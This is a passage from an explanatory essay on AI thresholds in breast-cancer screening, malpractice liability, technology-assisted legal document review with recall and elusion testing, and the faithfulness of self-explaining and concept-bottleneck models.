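Hospitals will rarely use exactly what MASAI tested. The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara with one model of mammography machine, and radiologists at a single Swedish unit read all the scans. Most of the radiologists were experienced, and only those with more than two years in breast imaging could read alone.

In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 on 117,709 old mammograms from Norway. Two radiologists had originally read each scan without software, and the researchers knew which women had gone on to develop cancer. The older version gave a score of 10 to 642 of the 737 cancers found at screening, and the newer version gave that score to 689. The newer version did no better on the 200 interval cancers, giving a 10 to 89 of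 them, compared with 90 for the older version.

These totals are similar, but the update changed which interval cancers scored 10. Twenty-three rose to that score, while 24 fell below it. Under MASAI's rules, each of those 47 women would have had a different number of readers depending on which version her clinic had installed. Results also varied within a single version, with version 1.7 giving a 10 to 10% of the Norwegian scans but 7% of the Swedish ones.

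*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a similar problem with Google's software in England. When researchers installed it at 12 screening sites, the scans differed enough from the earlier test data that they had to reset the threshold. The software did not affect anyone's care in that study. A hospital that used a published trial's threshold in routine screening might not find out that it was wrong until interval cancers began to accumulate.

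MASAI also cannot show how much of its benefit came from choosing which scans to read twice. Taking a reader away from 92% of scans is unlikely by itself to increase the number of cancers found. The marks and scores probably account for much of the gain by drawing readers' attention to areas they would have passed over. Lång and colleagues designed the procedure to exploit bias, hoping that low scores would make radiologists less inclined to raise false alarms and high scores would make them less inclined to dismiss cancers. A hospital that used the scores to drop second readers but left out the marks would be using an untested procedure.

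### Scans that nobody reads

Screening programmes could also use the scores to decide which scans no radiologist needs to read. Radiologists read 30,464 scans with scores of 1 to 7 and found six cancers. Had they skipped those scans, they would have avoided about two-thirds of the remaining readings but missed the six cancers, 2.5% of all those found. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of ways to use such software, reports that studies that cleared the lowest-risk scans automatically removed between 20% and 70% of scans from the radiologists' work.

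A team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, of the Reina Sofía University Hospital in Córdoba, tested AI triage on 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024. They published the results in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026). The software classified low-risk scans as normal without a human reader, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read only about a third of the scans.

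The radiologists' workload fell by 64%, and the number of cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But the share of women called back rose by 15%, and the procedure failed the trial's non-inferiority test on that measure. Both rates rose on ordinary mammograms but stayed stable in tomosynthesis, which builds up a layered image of the breast. For every 1,000 women screened with ordinary mammograms, the procedure found 1.6 more cancers and led to about 13 more call-backs, or roughly eight for each extra cancer.

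According to ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), the researchers in Córdoba put every examination through both procedures, so two radiologists also read the scans that the software had cleared. This was a good way to test the idea safely, because no woman depended on the software alone. The fire department in the earlier example had no such check. However, the trial cannot show how many interval cancers would follow if radiologists did not read those scans, because the standard readers could catch some of the misses.

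The overall gain can also hide a loss for some women. If radiologists find 40 additional cancers among the scans they read with software and miss 10 among the scans they no longer read, the total rises by 30. But the 10 women whose cancers were missed would have been better off under double reading, and they are not among the 40 who benefited.

The Norwegian data give an idea of how many women that might be. Of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, 32 were on scans that version 1.7 scored from 1 to 7. With version 2.1, the number was 10. Larsen and colleagues report that for both versions, 99.9% of low-scoring scans belonged to women who did not develop cancer before the next screening. Among all the women screened, the figure was already 99.2%.

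At least one radiologist read every scan in MASAI, so it does not justify leaving these scans unread either. Jessie Gommers, quoted by ecancer, said the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI".

### When the only reader misses a cancer

Suppose the software gives a woman's mammogram a low score of 6, and the hospital has decided that scans with that score do not need a second reader. One radiologist reads the scan and sees nothing. Fourteen months later the woman is diagnosed with breast cancer, and a specialist looking back at the scan sees a suspicious shadow that the radiologist overlooked. Nobody can establish whether a second reader would have noticed it. The benefit of double reading is an average over thousands of women, so it is hard to prove in a single case.

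Radiologists disagree about who should be liable when software contributes to an error. *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) cites a survey of 675 members of the European Society of Radiology in which 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility, while another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Some radiologists now explain in their reports why they disagreed with the software. This gives them evidence they could use in court, but it takes time and doesn't help when both they and the software miss a cancer.

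A doctor usually makes the final decision, and *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article on the UK and Ireland, found courts reluctant to hold developers liable for that reason. Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall, told the *American Journal of Managed Care* (AJMC, 2026) that he expects software companies to be in a better position to "immunize themselves from liability". He did not say how, though contracts with hospitals would be an obvious way. Developers would have a weaker defence if no doctor read the scans, because they could not point to a doctor's decision. Lång and colleagues favour keeping a radiologist in charge partly because this satisfies existing legal requirements, whereas the law on software that reads alone is uncertain.

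The hospital's part is easier to overlook. It bought the software, accepted the threshold and removed the second reader, and the radiologist on duty could change none of these decisions. After MASAI, a hospital using the same procedure could argue that women as a group were no worse off, and probably better off, than under double reading. That may be a good reason for the policy, but it does not settle whether this radiologist read this scan carefully enough.

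### How mock jurors assign blame

In the United States, a jury may decide such a case. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment on how jurors might reason. Researchers told ordinary people about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and randomly varied what they said about the AI software. Some participants learned that the software had also missed the problem, and others learned that it had flagged it. Some participants were also told how often the software was wrong.

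The table shows the share of participants who sided with the patient suing the radiologist. It combines figures from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* and 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025).

| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No software involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
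| Software also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Software also missed it, with its rate of misses | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| Software flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| Software flagged it, with its rate of false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants were much harsher on a radiologist who had overruled a correct flag. For the brain bleed, that harshness disappeared when they learned half of the software's flags were false alarms. When the software had also missed the problem, they judged the radiologist about as they would have with no software.

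The woman with a score of 6 falls into this last group, so the low score alone would probably do little to protect her radiologist. Telling jurors the software's rate of misses might help him more. But that rate is the software's elusion, which is bound to be low when so few women have cancer. The patient's lawyer would therefore have reason to ask for the software's recall instead.

In a follow-up study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the software had flagged. According to AJMC (2026), in one version the radiologist read the scan once, with the software's result available. In the other, he read it without the software and then again with it, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. Participants sided with the patient more often when the radiologist had read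 the scan only once, a difference of almost 50% according to Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026).

The patient's injury was identical in both versions, so participants were judging how conscientious the radiologist seemed. MASAI's readers used the marks in a similar sequence, although they could see the score from the start. But the marks appeared only on scans scoring 8 or more, and according to AJMC (2026), nobody has tested whether a second look reduces blame when the software also misses the problem.

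Neither experiment tested how jurors would judge a hospital that had used software to drop the second reader. Both used short written summaries and no deliberation. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, describe an American pattern in which jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting a system's advice. They treat it as an open question whether this extends to countries where court-appointed experts assess liability instead of a jury. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, had studied this pattern with 2,000 American adults, using cases about treatment instead of scans.

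### Is the radiologist a crumple zone?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little power to control fails. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, the human operator protects the technology and the organisations behind it. According to Weightmans' *When AI Comes To The Coroner's Court* (2026), doctors' defence organisations similarly fear that clinicians will become the obvious focus of scrutiny even when they could see little of how the software reached its conclusions.

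A radiologist reading a mammogram is arguably not in this position, because he has the image in front of him and can call the woman back whatever the score. MASAI's readers called back 440 of the first 36,815 women with scores of 1 to 9, and 36 of those called back had cancer. A single reader who was unsure could also refer the scan to a meeting where two radiologists would decide together.

This objection is good when the first reader has a doubt, but much weaker when he notices nothing. He will not refer a scan that looks normal to him, and a large part of a second reader's job is to catch what the first did not notice. The first reader's working conditions also make cancers easy to miss. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads about 50 screening examinations an hour. At that speed, someone reading only scans with scores of 1 to 7 would find about one cancer every 100 hours.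 Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harmful deference to the software during the trial, but warn that it could develop as radiologists come to rely on the software.

So the radiologist can fairly be asked to answer for how he read the image. The hospital should answer for assigning only one reader, and for how many low-scoring scans it gave him in one session.

### The British approach

British policy currently leaves most of the responsibility with hospitals and clinicians. The law firm Weightmans summarises two publications from autumn 2026. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published a report in September, and the government accepted all of its recommendations. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, published guidance.

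According to Weightmans, NHS Resolution holds that the ordinary law of negligence still applies. A manufacturer may be responsible if a defective product causes harm, but healthcare providers must still deliver safe care and clinicians must still use their own judgement. It would be hard to hold the manufacturer responsible in the case of the woman with a score of 6, because software that is correct on 99.9% of low-scoring scans will sometimes be wrong without being defective.

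The Commission concentrates on what happens after a product goes on sale. It supports regulating software throughout its working life, with continuous monitoring of its performance in practice, instead of relying on a single approval. The Norwegian comparison is a good argument for this, since an update can change which women get a second reader even if the hospital changes nothing else. For breast screening, monitoring would have to include interval cancers, probably across many clinics because each has so few.

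Weightmans also advises hospitals to keep records that would show, years later, which version of a product was running and how it influenced a patient's care. The firm expects coroners to ask after a death, among other things, whether the software's output was "advisory or determinative". Under MASAI's procedure it was both, because the score advised the radiologist on whether to call the woman back and determined whether a second reader would examine the scan.

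## Legal document review: when nobody reads what the machine sets aside

In the Swedish breast-screening trial, at least one radiologist read each scan. In large American lawsuits, lawyers routinely use software to set aside most of the documents, and nobody reads those.

Lawyers have so many documents to review because of discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over evidence from its own files. The opponent requests categories of documents, such as everything about how a company set its prices. The company's lawyers then search its emails, chats and files for matching documents, called responsive documents. They may hold back confidential legal advice, but otherwise they must produce what they find, even if it loses them the case.

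A person who read 300 documents a day, with no days off, would need nine years to read a million, according to *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024). The documents in that study came from an Irish lawsuit over a failed insurance company, for which one side had collected more than 300 million.

### How technology-assisted review works

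In technology-assisted review (TAR), lawyers first label some documents as responsive or non-responsive. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, then scores the remaining documents by how closely they resemble the responsive ones. In early versions, lawyers labelled a single set of examples, called the seed set, before the classifier ranked the rest.

In the version that is probably most common now, the software repeatedly gives human reviewers the highest-scoring unread documents to label, then uses their labels to rescore the collection. Early batches may consist almost entirely of responsive documents, but the proportion falls as the review continues, and at some point the team stops. In the Irish case, ten barristers worked through batches of 200 documents and stopped after three consecutive batches in which fewer than 5% were responsive.

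Nobody reads the documents left when review stops, which lawyers call the null set or the discard pile. The stopping point works like the fire department's threshold. If 5% of the documents are relevant, a reviewer reads an average of 20 to find one.

Generative tools work from an instruction instead of examples. Lawyers write a prompt that explains the case and what counts as responsive, and a large language model applies it to each document separately. *Beyond the Bar*, an early study of GPT-4 in a live legal matter, prompted the model with the kind of review protocol that senior lawyers already write for human reviewers, which can run to dozens of pages. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, the tool Relativity aiR returns a recommendation for each document, with citations to the text and a written rationale, which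 may not reflect what drove the recommendation.

With the newer kind of TAR, a person has normally read each document that the company labels responsive. A generative tool can decide which documents are responsive, leaving people to check samples. It classifies every document it receives, so there is no stopping point to choose. How much it sets aside depends largely on how the lawyers word the prompt.

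### Sampling the discard pile

Lawyers usually test a review by reading a random sample of the discard pile. The share of responsive documents in the sample is an estimate of elusion, which lawyers can use to estimate how many responsive documents the review missed and therefore its recall.

Suppose a company has 10,000 documents and the numbers match those in the fire department example. Its lawyers read the 1,000 that the software selected and find 90 responsive ones. They then read a random sample of 300 from the other 9,000 and find none. Their best estimate of recall is therefore 100%, meaning that they missed no responsive documents.

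But a sample can also be clean when the lawyers missed many responsive documents. If 1% of the discard pile is responsive, each document drawn has a 99% chance of being non-responsive, and the chance that all 300 are non-responsive is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So at 95% confidence, the sample rules out an elusion above about 1%, but nothing lower. In a discard pile of 9,000, 1% is 90 documents. The lawyers may have found 90 responsive documents and missed another 90, for a recall of only 50%.

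The estimate is also sensitive to single documents. If one of the 300 is responsive, it represents 30 documents in the discard pile, and estimated recall drops from 100% to 75%. A second would lower it to 60%. How a reviewer labels two borderline emails can therefore determine whether the review looks excellent or mediocre.

The sample is still good at detecting severe failures. In the city with 300 hazards, where the software missed 210, a sample of 300 buildings would contain about seven of the missed hazards and would almost certainly reveal the problem. To rule out a recall below 80%, the lawyers would need a clean sample of about 1,100 documents, more than they read in the review itself. That is a large sample for 10,000 documents, but the required size hardly grows with the collection, and ten million documents in the same proportions would need a sample of only about 1,200.

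### Misses outside the discard pile

This test also misses responsive documents that a reviewer opened and wrongly labeled non-responsive. Those documents aren't in the discard pile, so even a larger sample of the pile would not find them.

Douglas Forrest, who advises plaintiffs on discovery, gives a hypothetical example in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. Reviewers have labelled 250,000 documents responsive and 750,000 non-responsive, and four million are unread. An elusion test, which samples only the unread documents, finds that 2% are responsive. That implies 80,000 misses and a recall of 76%. Sampling the reviewers' labels then shows that they were wrong about 10% of the documents they labelled responsive and 40% of those they labelled non-responsive. The wrongly rejected documents add 300,000 misses, and recall falls to 37%. Forty per cent is a very high error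 rate, but the elusion test would have produced the same 76% at any error rate.

The alternative is a stratified sample, which draws separately from the documents that reviewers accepted, those they rejected and those they never saw. The person who checks the sample should not know which group each document came from. Maura Grossman, a specialist in this kind of search, set out such a procedure in 2018 as a court-appointed special master in a price-fixing case about broiler chickens.

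Grossman was also one of the researchers on the Irish study, which compared the two tests. The barristers searched 169,000 of the documents, topic by topic, with a leading company's tool and again with a tool developed by Grossman and Gordon Cormack. The table shows estimates of the company tool's recall for the six topics with a complete comparison.

| Topic | Elusion test, original reviewers | Same sample, independent reviewer | Blind stratified sample |
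|---|---|---|---|
| Technical reserves | 94% | 94% | 65% |
| Claims handling | 89% | 98% | 69% |
| Underwriting and pricing | 40% | 54% | 54% |
| Audit work | 40% | 32% | 24% |
| Dealings with a related business | 67% | 93% | 42% |
| Financing and guarantees | 91% | 40% | 55% |

The original reviewers' elusion test put recall 16 to 36 percentage points higher than the blind sample did on five topics, and 14 points lower on underwriting.

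O'Halloran and colleagues attribute the inflated figures partly to reviewer bias. People who check their own discard pile know that it isn't supposed to contain anything responsive, and that finding something could prolong a nearly finished job. This explanation is plausible, but the middle column gives it little support. If the original reviewers had been lenient with themselves, an independent reviewer should have found more misses and reported a lower recall. The independent estimate was lower on two topics and higher on three. The swing from 91% to 40% on the last topic looks more like two people disagreeing about a few documents, each of which represented many others. The wrong labels that an elusion test never examines probably explain more of the gap.

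The study covers one lawsuit, and two of the researchers owned the tool that performed best. The team also wanted to convince the court that this tool was no worse than the one their opponents were using.

Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, in which 24 reviewers used technology-assisted review (TAR) on 45,004 documents from a public archive about the opioid manufacturer Mallinckrodt. A sample of their discard pile contained nothing responsive, so the standard test reported 100% recall, meaning the team had found every responsive document. An expert then read a random sample of the whole collection without seeing the earlier labels, and by his judgement the team had found 64% of the responsive documents. The reviewers had opened the ones they missed and rejected them.

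### From Da Silva Moore to Schulte

American courts accepted TAR in 2012, when Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, approved its use in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. Peck wrote that if someone challenged the method, he might care less about the science inside the software than about whether it had "produced responsive documents with reasonably high recall and high precision". Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust, understanding how a system reasons and evaluating its output, and Peck was relying on the second.

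In 2015 Peck called it "black letter law" that courts would let a party use TAR on its own documents. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) says courts never settled how much the other side may learn about the process. Some judges have demanded better tests. In 2025, in litigation over insulin prices, a magistrate judge rejected a defendant's plan to sample only its discard pile and ordered the stratified method from the chicken case. She said she was reluctant to impose an opponent's test on a company, but the defendant hadn't shown that its own test was reasonable.

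Generative review reached the courts later. Early in 2026, Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) stated that no authority had yet declared it reasonable to let such tools decide which documents are responsive. The first prominent dispute over their use arose in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a proposed class action by LinkedIn Premium subscribers who claim that LinkedIn monopolised its market and overcharged them.

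In May 2026 LinkedIn told the plaintiffs how it would search the files of 19 employees. It would first keep only the documents that matched at least one of 25 search strings. Relativity aiR would then classify the remaining 204,444 documents as responsive or not, without training examples, and people would check samples from each category.

The plaintiffs asked the court to forbid the search strings and to make LinkedIn run aiR on the complete files. They also asked for figures on how well aiR was working, including elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of people checking its decisions. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused all of these requests in an order she signed on 30 June 2026.

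She found that the plaintiffs had objected to filtering in general without showing that these particular search strings were too narrow. Running aiR on everything would also be expensive, since two employees alone had about 800 gigabytes of files. But she ordered the two sides to discuss the strings, and the plaintiffs could return to court if they failed to agree.

The plaintiffs had reason to worry about the filter, because a document that matches no search string never reaches aiR and so won't appear in a sample of the documents aiR rejects. When a party filters twice, overall recall is the product of the recall at each stage. In Forrest's example, the search terms find half of the responsive documents and the review finds 70% of those, so the party finds only 35% of the responsive documents.

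Beeler refused the performance figures for two reasons. First, the parties' agreed protocol for electronic documents required them only to disclose that they were using TAR. She treated aiR as a form of TAR, and LinkedIn had disclosed it. Second, the plaintiffs were asking for "discovery on discovery", or evidence about how the other side searched for evidence. She held that such requests need a "specific deficiency" in what the other side has produced, and that "mere speculation" is not enough, as quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026). The plaintiffs had pointed only to the figure of 204,444 documents, which did not by itself prove a deficiency.

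Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) defends treating aiR as technology-assisted review because a language model is just another predictive engine in a familiar process. This is largely right for measuring missed documents, since a blind stratified sample works the same way whether a classifier or a language model rejected the documents.

The order does not bind other courts, and it depends heavily on the protocol. ACEDS's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026) points out that the parties negotiated the protocol in 2023 without providing for generative review and never tried to amend it.

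The plaintiffs also did not object to aiR making the final decisions, and nobody asked Beeler to rule on whether AI could be used. In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, Peck (2026), now at the law firm DLA Piper, and a colleague nevertheless describe the order as the first federal decision to accept generative AI in that role. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026) are more careful, noting in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* that Beeler never declared that she was approving the use of AI.

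Two more orders from the Northern District of California followed within a week. On 2 July, in the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) case against Uber, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered the company to hand over a random sample of 300 non-responsive documents from its seed set. According to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026), he refused to raise Uber's recall target from 75% to 85%. The sample lets the FTC check the examples the software learned from, but it does not measure what the software later missed.

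On 7 July, a magistrate judge entered a protocol that both sides had negotiated in *James v. Cerebras*. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reports that the protocol gives each side much of what the LinkedIn plaintiffs wanted. The parties must disclose their prompts and sample the documents that the AI rejects, and they expect at most 3% of the rejected documents to be relevant (the elusion rate).

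That ceiling can allow a review to miss most of the responsive documents. In the earlier example, 3% of the 9,000 unread documents is 270, so a review that found 90 responsive documents and missed 270 would meet the ceiling with a recall of 25%. A 3% ceiling gives more protection in a collection where a large share of the documents are responsive. A party that wants protection from misses would do better to negotiate a minimum recall, measured with a stratified sample.

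### The lawyer who signs

Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes a named lawyer accountable for the search behind a discovery response. The lawyer must personally sign the response, and by signing certifies that it is based on a reasonable inquiry. If the certification breaks the rule without substantial justification, the judge must penalise the lawyer, the client or both.

ComplexDiscovery notes that the rule has never required lawyers to read every document. When software makes the decisions, the reasonable inquiry is mostly writing and testing the prompt, sampling the results and keeping records. A lawyer cannot explain each of 204,444 decisions, but she can explain why she worded the prompt as she did and why she considered the sample large enough.

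The signing lawyer is better placed than the radiologist who reads a scan alone, because the lawyer usually has a say in how the search works. She can also refuse to sign if she thinks the search is inadequate.

The lawyer cannot point to an official approval of the software either. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools* reported in January 2021 that no recognised body certified TAR tools or the procedures used to test them. Cameron argues that lawyers do not meet their duty by repeating a tool's own figure for its performance, and the supposed 100% in the Redgrave study shows why. Still, the rule requires only a reasonable search, so a lawyer could follow an accepted procedure and sign in good faith, yet hand over two-thirds of the responsive documents.

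### Who bears the cost of a miss

When a review misses an important document, the other side loses the evidence. The company that ran the search may benefit if the document would have hurt its case, whereas a hospital gains nothing from a missed cancer. Lawyers who deliberately hide evidence risk severe penalties, but a company can be satisfied with a mediocre search without hiding anything.

Only the company holds the data needed to estimate elusion. If other judges follow *Schulte*, an opponent will have to identify a specific gap before seeing the estimate. Sometimes this is possible, such as when an email mentions a missing attachment or a third party produces its copy of a conversation that the company did not produce. Forrest expects AI to make such comparisons much cheaper for small legal teams. But these comparisons can't reveal a missing document that left no trace elsewhere, such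 as a damaging memo that a manager wrote and never sent to anyone.

The best reply relies on proportionality, the principle that discovery should not cost more than it is worth to the case. If suspicion were enough to justify an audit, many lawsuits would include a second dispute about how each side had searched its files. Toal and colleagues defend the settled view that a company is generally best placed to decide how to search its own data, and that courts should not second-guess it without evidence of failure.

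Proportionality is a convincing reason not to make LinkedIn process several terabytes of files, but a weaker reason to let it withhold the performance figures. If LinkedIn already estimates elusion for its own quality control, sending the plaintiffs the number would add almost no expense. The expense would come later, when the plaintiffs disputed the sample or demanded another search. Courts can limit that expense, as Hixson did by ordering Uber to hand over 300 documents without changing the recall target.

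Another reply is that people are bad at this work too. In a 1985 study by Blair and Maron, which O'Halloran and colleagues describe, experienced searchers stopped when they believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found 20%. *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017) cites an estimate that 65% recall at 65% precision is about the practical limit for any search, because people agree with one another about relevance no better than that. The paper adds that some forms of TAR reportedly do considerably better.

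The Redgrave study also supports this view. aiR found 88% of the responsive documents, while the team of 24 found 64% in the same set, although aiR also flagged more documents that were not responsive. It needed 18 hours of one lawyer's time, compared with 1,123 hours for the team. It would be perverse to require disclosures about the better method that opponents never received about human review.

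The expert whose judgement served as the standard first labelled 73 of 1,000 documents responsive, then added ten more after reading the tool's reasons for selecting them. By his revised count, he had initially missed about 12% of the responsive documents. Cameron objects that nobody tested whether reading the tool's reasons could also have led him to reject documents he had accepted, and no second expert judged whether his changes were correct or he had merely been persuaded.

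Human error is a good reason to let LinkedIn use aiR, but it also makes the missing figures more important. LinkedIn assured the plaintiffs that people would check samples of the tool's decisions. If people often disagree about which documents are responsive, that assurance means little unless we know what the checkers found and whether they judged the documents without seeing the tool's decisions.

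The plaintiffs had more say than the tenants in the fire department's unselected buildings, because they helped negotiate the protocol. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* advises parties that want performance figures to write the requirement into the protocol before discovery begins. At that point, though, the party asking for documents has seen little of the other side's files and may not know what software that side will use.

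## Models that explain their own choices: how they work and whether the explanations are true

Relativity aiR, the tool LinkedIn used, gives a written reason for its decision on each document. If the reasons are true, a lawyer can check how the tool decides as well as how often it is right. Jacovi and colleagues count that kind of understanding as one of the two sources of warranted trust. This understanding depends on faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what caused the output. A plausible explanation can still be unfaithful. For example, a tool might reject an email because it is short but give as its reason that the email is about a birthday party. The lawyer may find that reason sensible without learning anything about how the tool works.

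### Explaining a finished model

Many explanations come from a second program applied to a finished model. One such program, LIME, feeds the model many altered copies of an item, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. Another method, the saliency map, highlights the pixels in an image that most affect the output. An organisation that already owns a model may have no other way to get explanations.

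A program that explains another model's choices can be wrong about that model. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) reports a test in which faint noise was added to an image of a handwritten digit. The model's confidence in its answer changed by no more than 0.0001, but the explanations from several popular methods changed considerably. *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI* (Elton, 2020) describes an experiment in which researchers deleted the parts of images that saliency methods had marked as important, then retrained the network. Those parts mattered no more than parts chosen at random.

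A self-explaining model produces an explanation as part of producing its output, so no separate program is needed to explain the output. Whether the explanation is faithful depends on how tightly the model's design ties it to the output.

### A score that adds up

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tie the two together by making the output a sum. Their self-explaining network first measures how strongly each of a few concepts is present in an item x. It calls these values h(x). It then gives each concept a weight, or relevance, θ(x), which can be positive or negative. The output is

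f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

and the explanation is the list of concepts with their values and weights.

Suppose the fire department used such a network, and it produced these numbers for the block of flats that missed the threshold and later burned down.

| Concept | Value h | Weight θ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old wiring | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Past violations | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
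| Sprinklers | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.20 |
| Score | | | 0.33 |

If the threshold is 0.35, the block gets no visit, and the table shows that this is because of the sprinklers. Without them, the score would have been 0.53.

An ordinary scoring formula uses the same weights for every building. Here a neural network sets new weights for each one, so sprinklers can count for more in a tower than in a bungalow. This makes the model more powerful, but it could also make the explanations worthless. For example, a neighbouring block might differ only in having slightly fewer sprinklers, with a value of 0.4. The network could give it weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, which also produce a score of 0.33. According to that explanation, the wiring hardly matters and sprinklers make a building more dangerous.

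Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola prevent this with a penalty during training. If the weight on wiring is 0.6, then raising the wiring value from 0.80 to 0.81 should raise the score by about 0.006. The network pays a penalty to the extent that its score responds differently. Formally, the penalty is the size of

∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)

where ∇f(x) is how the score actually responds to small changes in the input, and J(x) is how the concept values respond. The second term is therefore how the score would respond if the weights stayed fixed. With similar weights, the neighbouring block would score 0.37 and get a visit.

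The penalty can reduce accuracy, but the loss was small in tests. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 99.1% with no penalty to 98.7% with the strongest one. The researchers also trained a network on data about COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to judge whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. It reached 82.0% accuracy, compared with 78.5% for a standard statistical model. The penalty made the explanations more consistent for two people who differed only in whether the data listed them as African American. But the network had learned to reproduce the company's scores, so its explanations describe how the network produces them and could be wrong about how COMPAS does.

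To test faithfulness, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set a concept's weight to zero and compared the drop in the model's confidence with the relevance given in its explanation. In a model that adds up contributions, the two will match closely because the explanation is the last step of the calculation. But the explanation doesn't show the earlier steps, which happen inside neural networks. If the network had learned to infer "old wiring" from a building's postcode, the table for the block of flats would look the same.

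The concepts may also be hard to interpret. When no expert supplies them, the network learns its own, and people have to guess what each means from the examples that score highest on it. One concept in the digit experiment seemed to represent diagonal strokes.

The penalty stabilises the weights but not the concepts, and Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) exploited this in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*. They altered an image of a 9 so that the network still classified it as a 9, but its concept values resembled those of a 2. They had to craft such images deliberately, so this is mainly a worry where someone has a reason to tamper with the data.

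### Concepts that people choose

In a concept-bottleneck model, people name the concepts before training, so no one has to guess what they are afterward. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), one such model grades arthritis from knee X-rays. It first predicts ten features that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and then predicts severity from those ten values alone. Someone has to label every training X-ray with the features as well as the grade.

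The restriction had little effect on accuracy. On 36,369 knee examinations, the best bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.42 of a grade, slightly better than an ordinary network's 0.44. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour, the best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

If the model mistakes a blemish on the image for a bone spur, a radiologist can also correct the value for that concept, and the model recalculates the grade. In the experiments, such corrections improved accuracy substantially. Editing a concept also directly tests the explanation's faithfulness, because the grade should change if the model uses that concept.

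The main weakness of these models is leakage, which means that a concept's value carries information beyond the concept itself. Most bottleneck models pass on a probability instead of a plain yes or no. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that had to tell odd digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", on images that included no fours or fives. The correct value of both concepts was always no, so the model should have done no better than guessing, with 50% accuracy, but it reached 69%.

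It could do this because the probabilities reflected the shapes of the digits. A nine looks more like a four than a zero does, so it may get a higher probability of being a four, even though both probabilities are low. The second stage of the model learned to use these differences. Anyone reading the explanation would have thought the model was checking for fours and fives.

The first stage of that model had been trained without knowledge of the odd-or-even task, a common precaution against leakage. Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues also built a task that depended on three independent facts and gave a model only two of them. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A network given the true yes-or-no values of the two facts scored 0.875. The bottleneck model scored 0.999, so its values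 for those two facts must also have carried information about the third.

Rounding each probability to yes or no is an obvious remedy for leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as whatever the probabilities reveal about the output beyond the yes-or-no values, so by that definition rounding removes all of it. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) also treats rounded models as free of leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can reveal a surprising amount about the data. Rounding also discards useful information. The fire department would have to treat wiring that is probably old the same as wiring that is certainly old.

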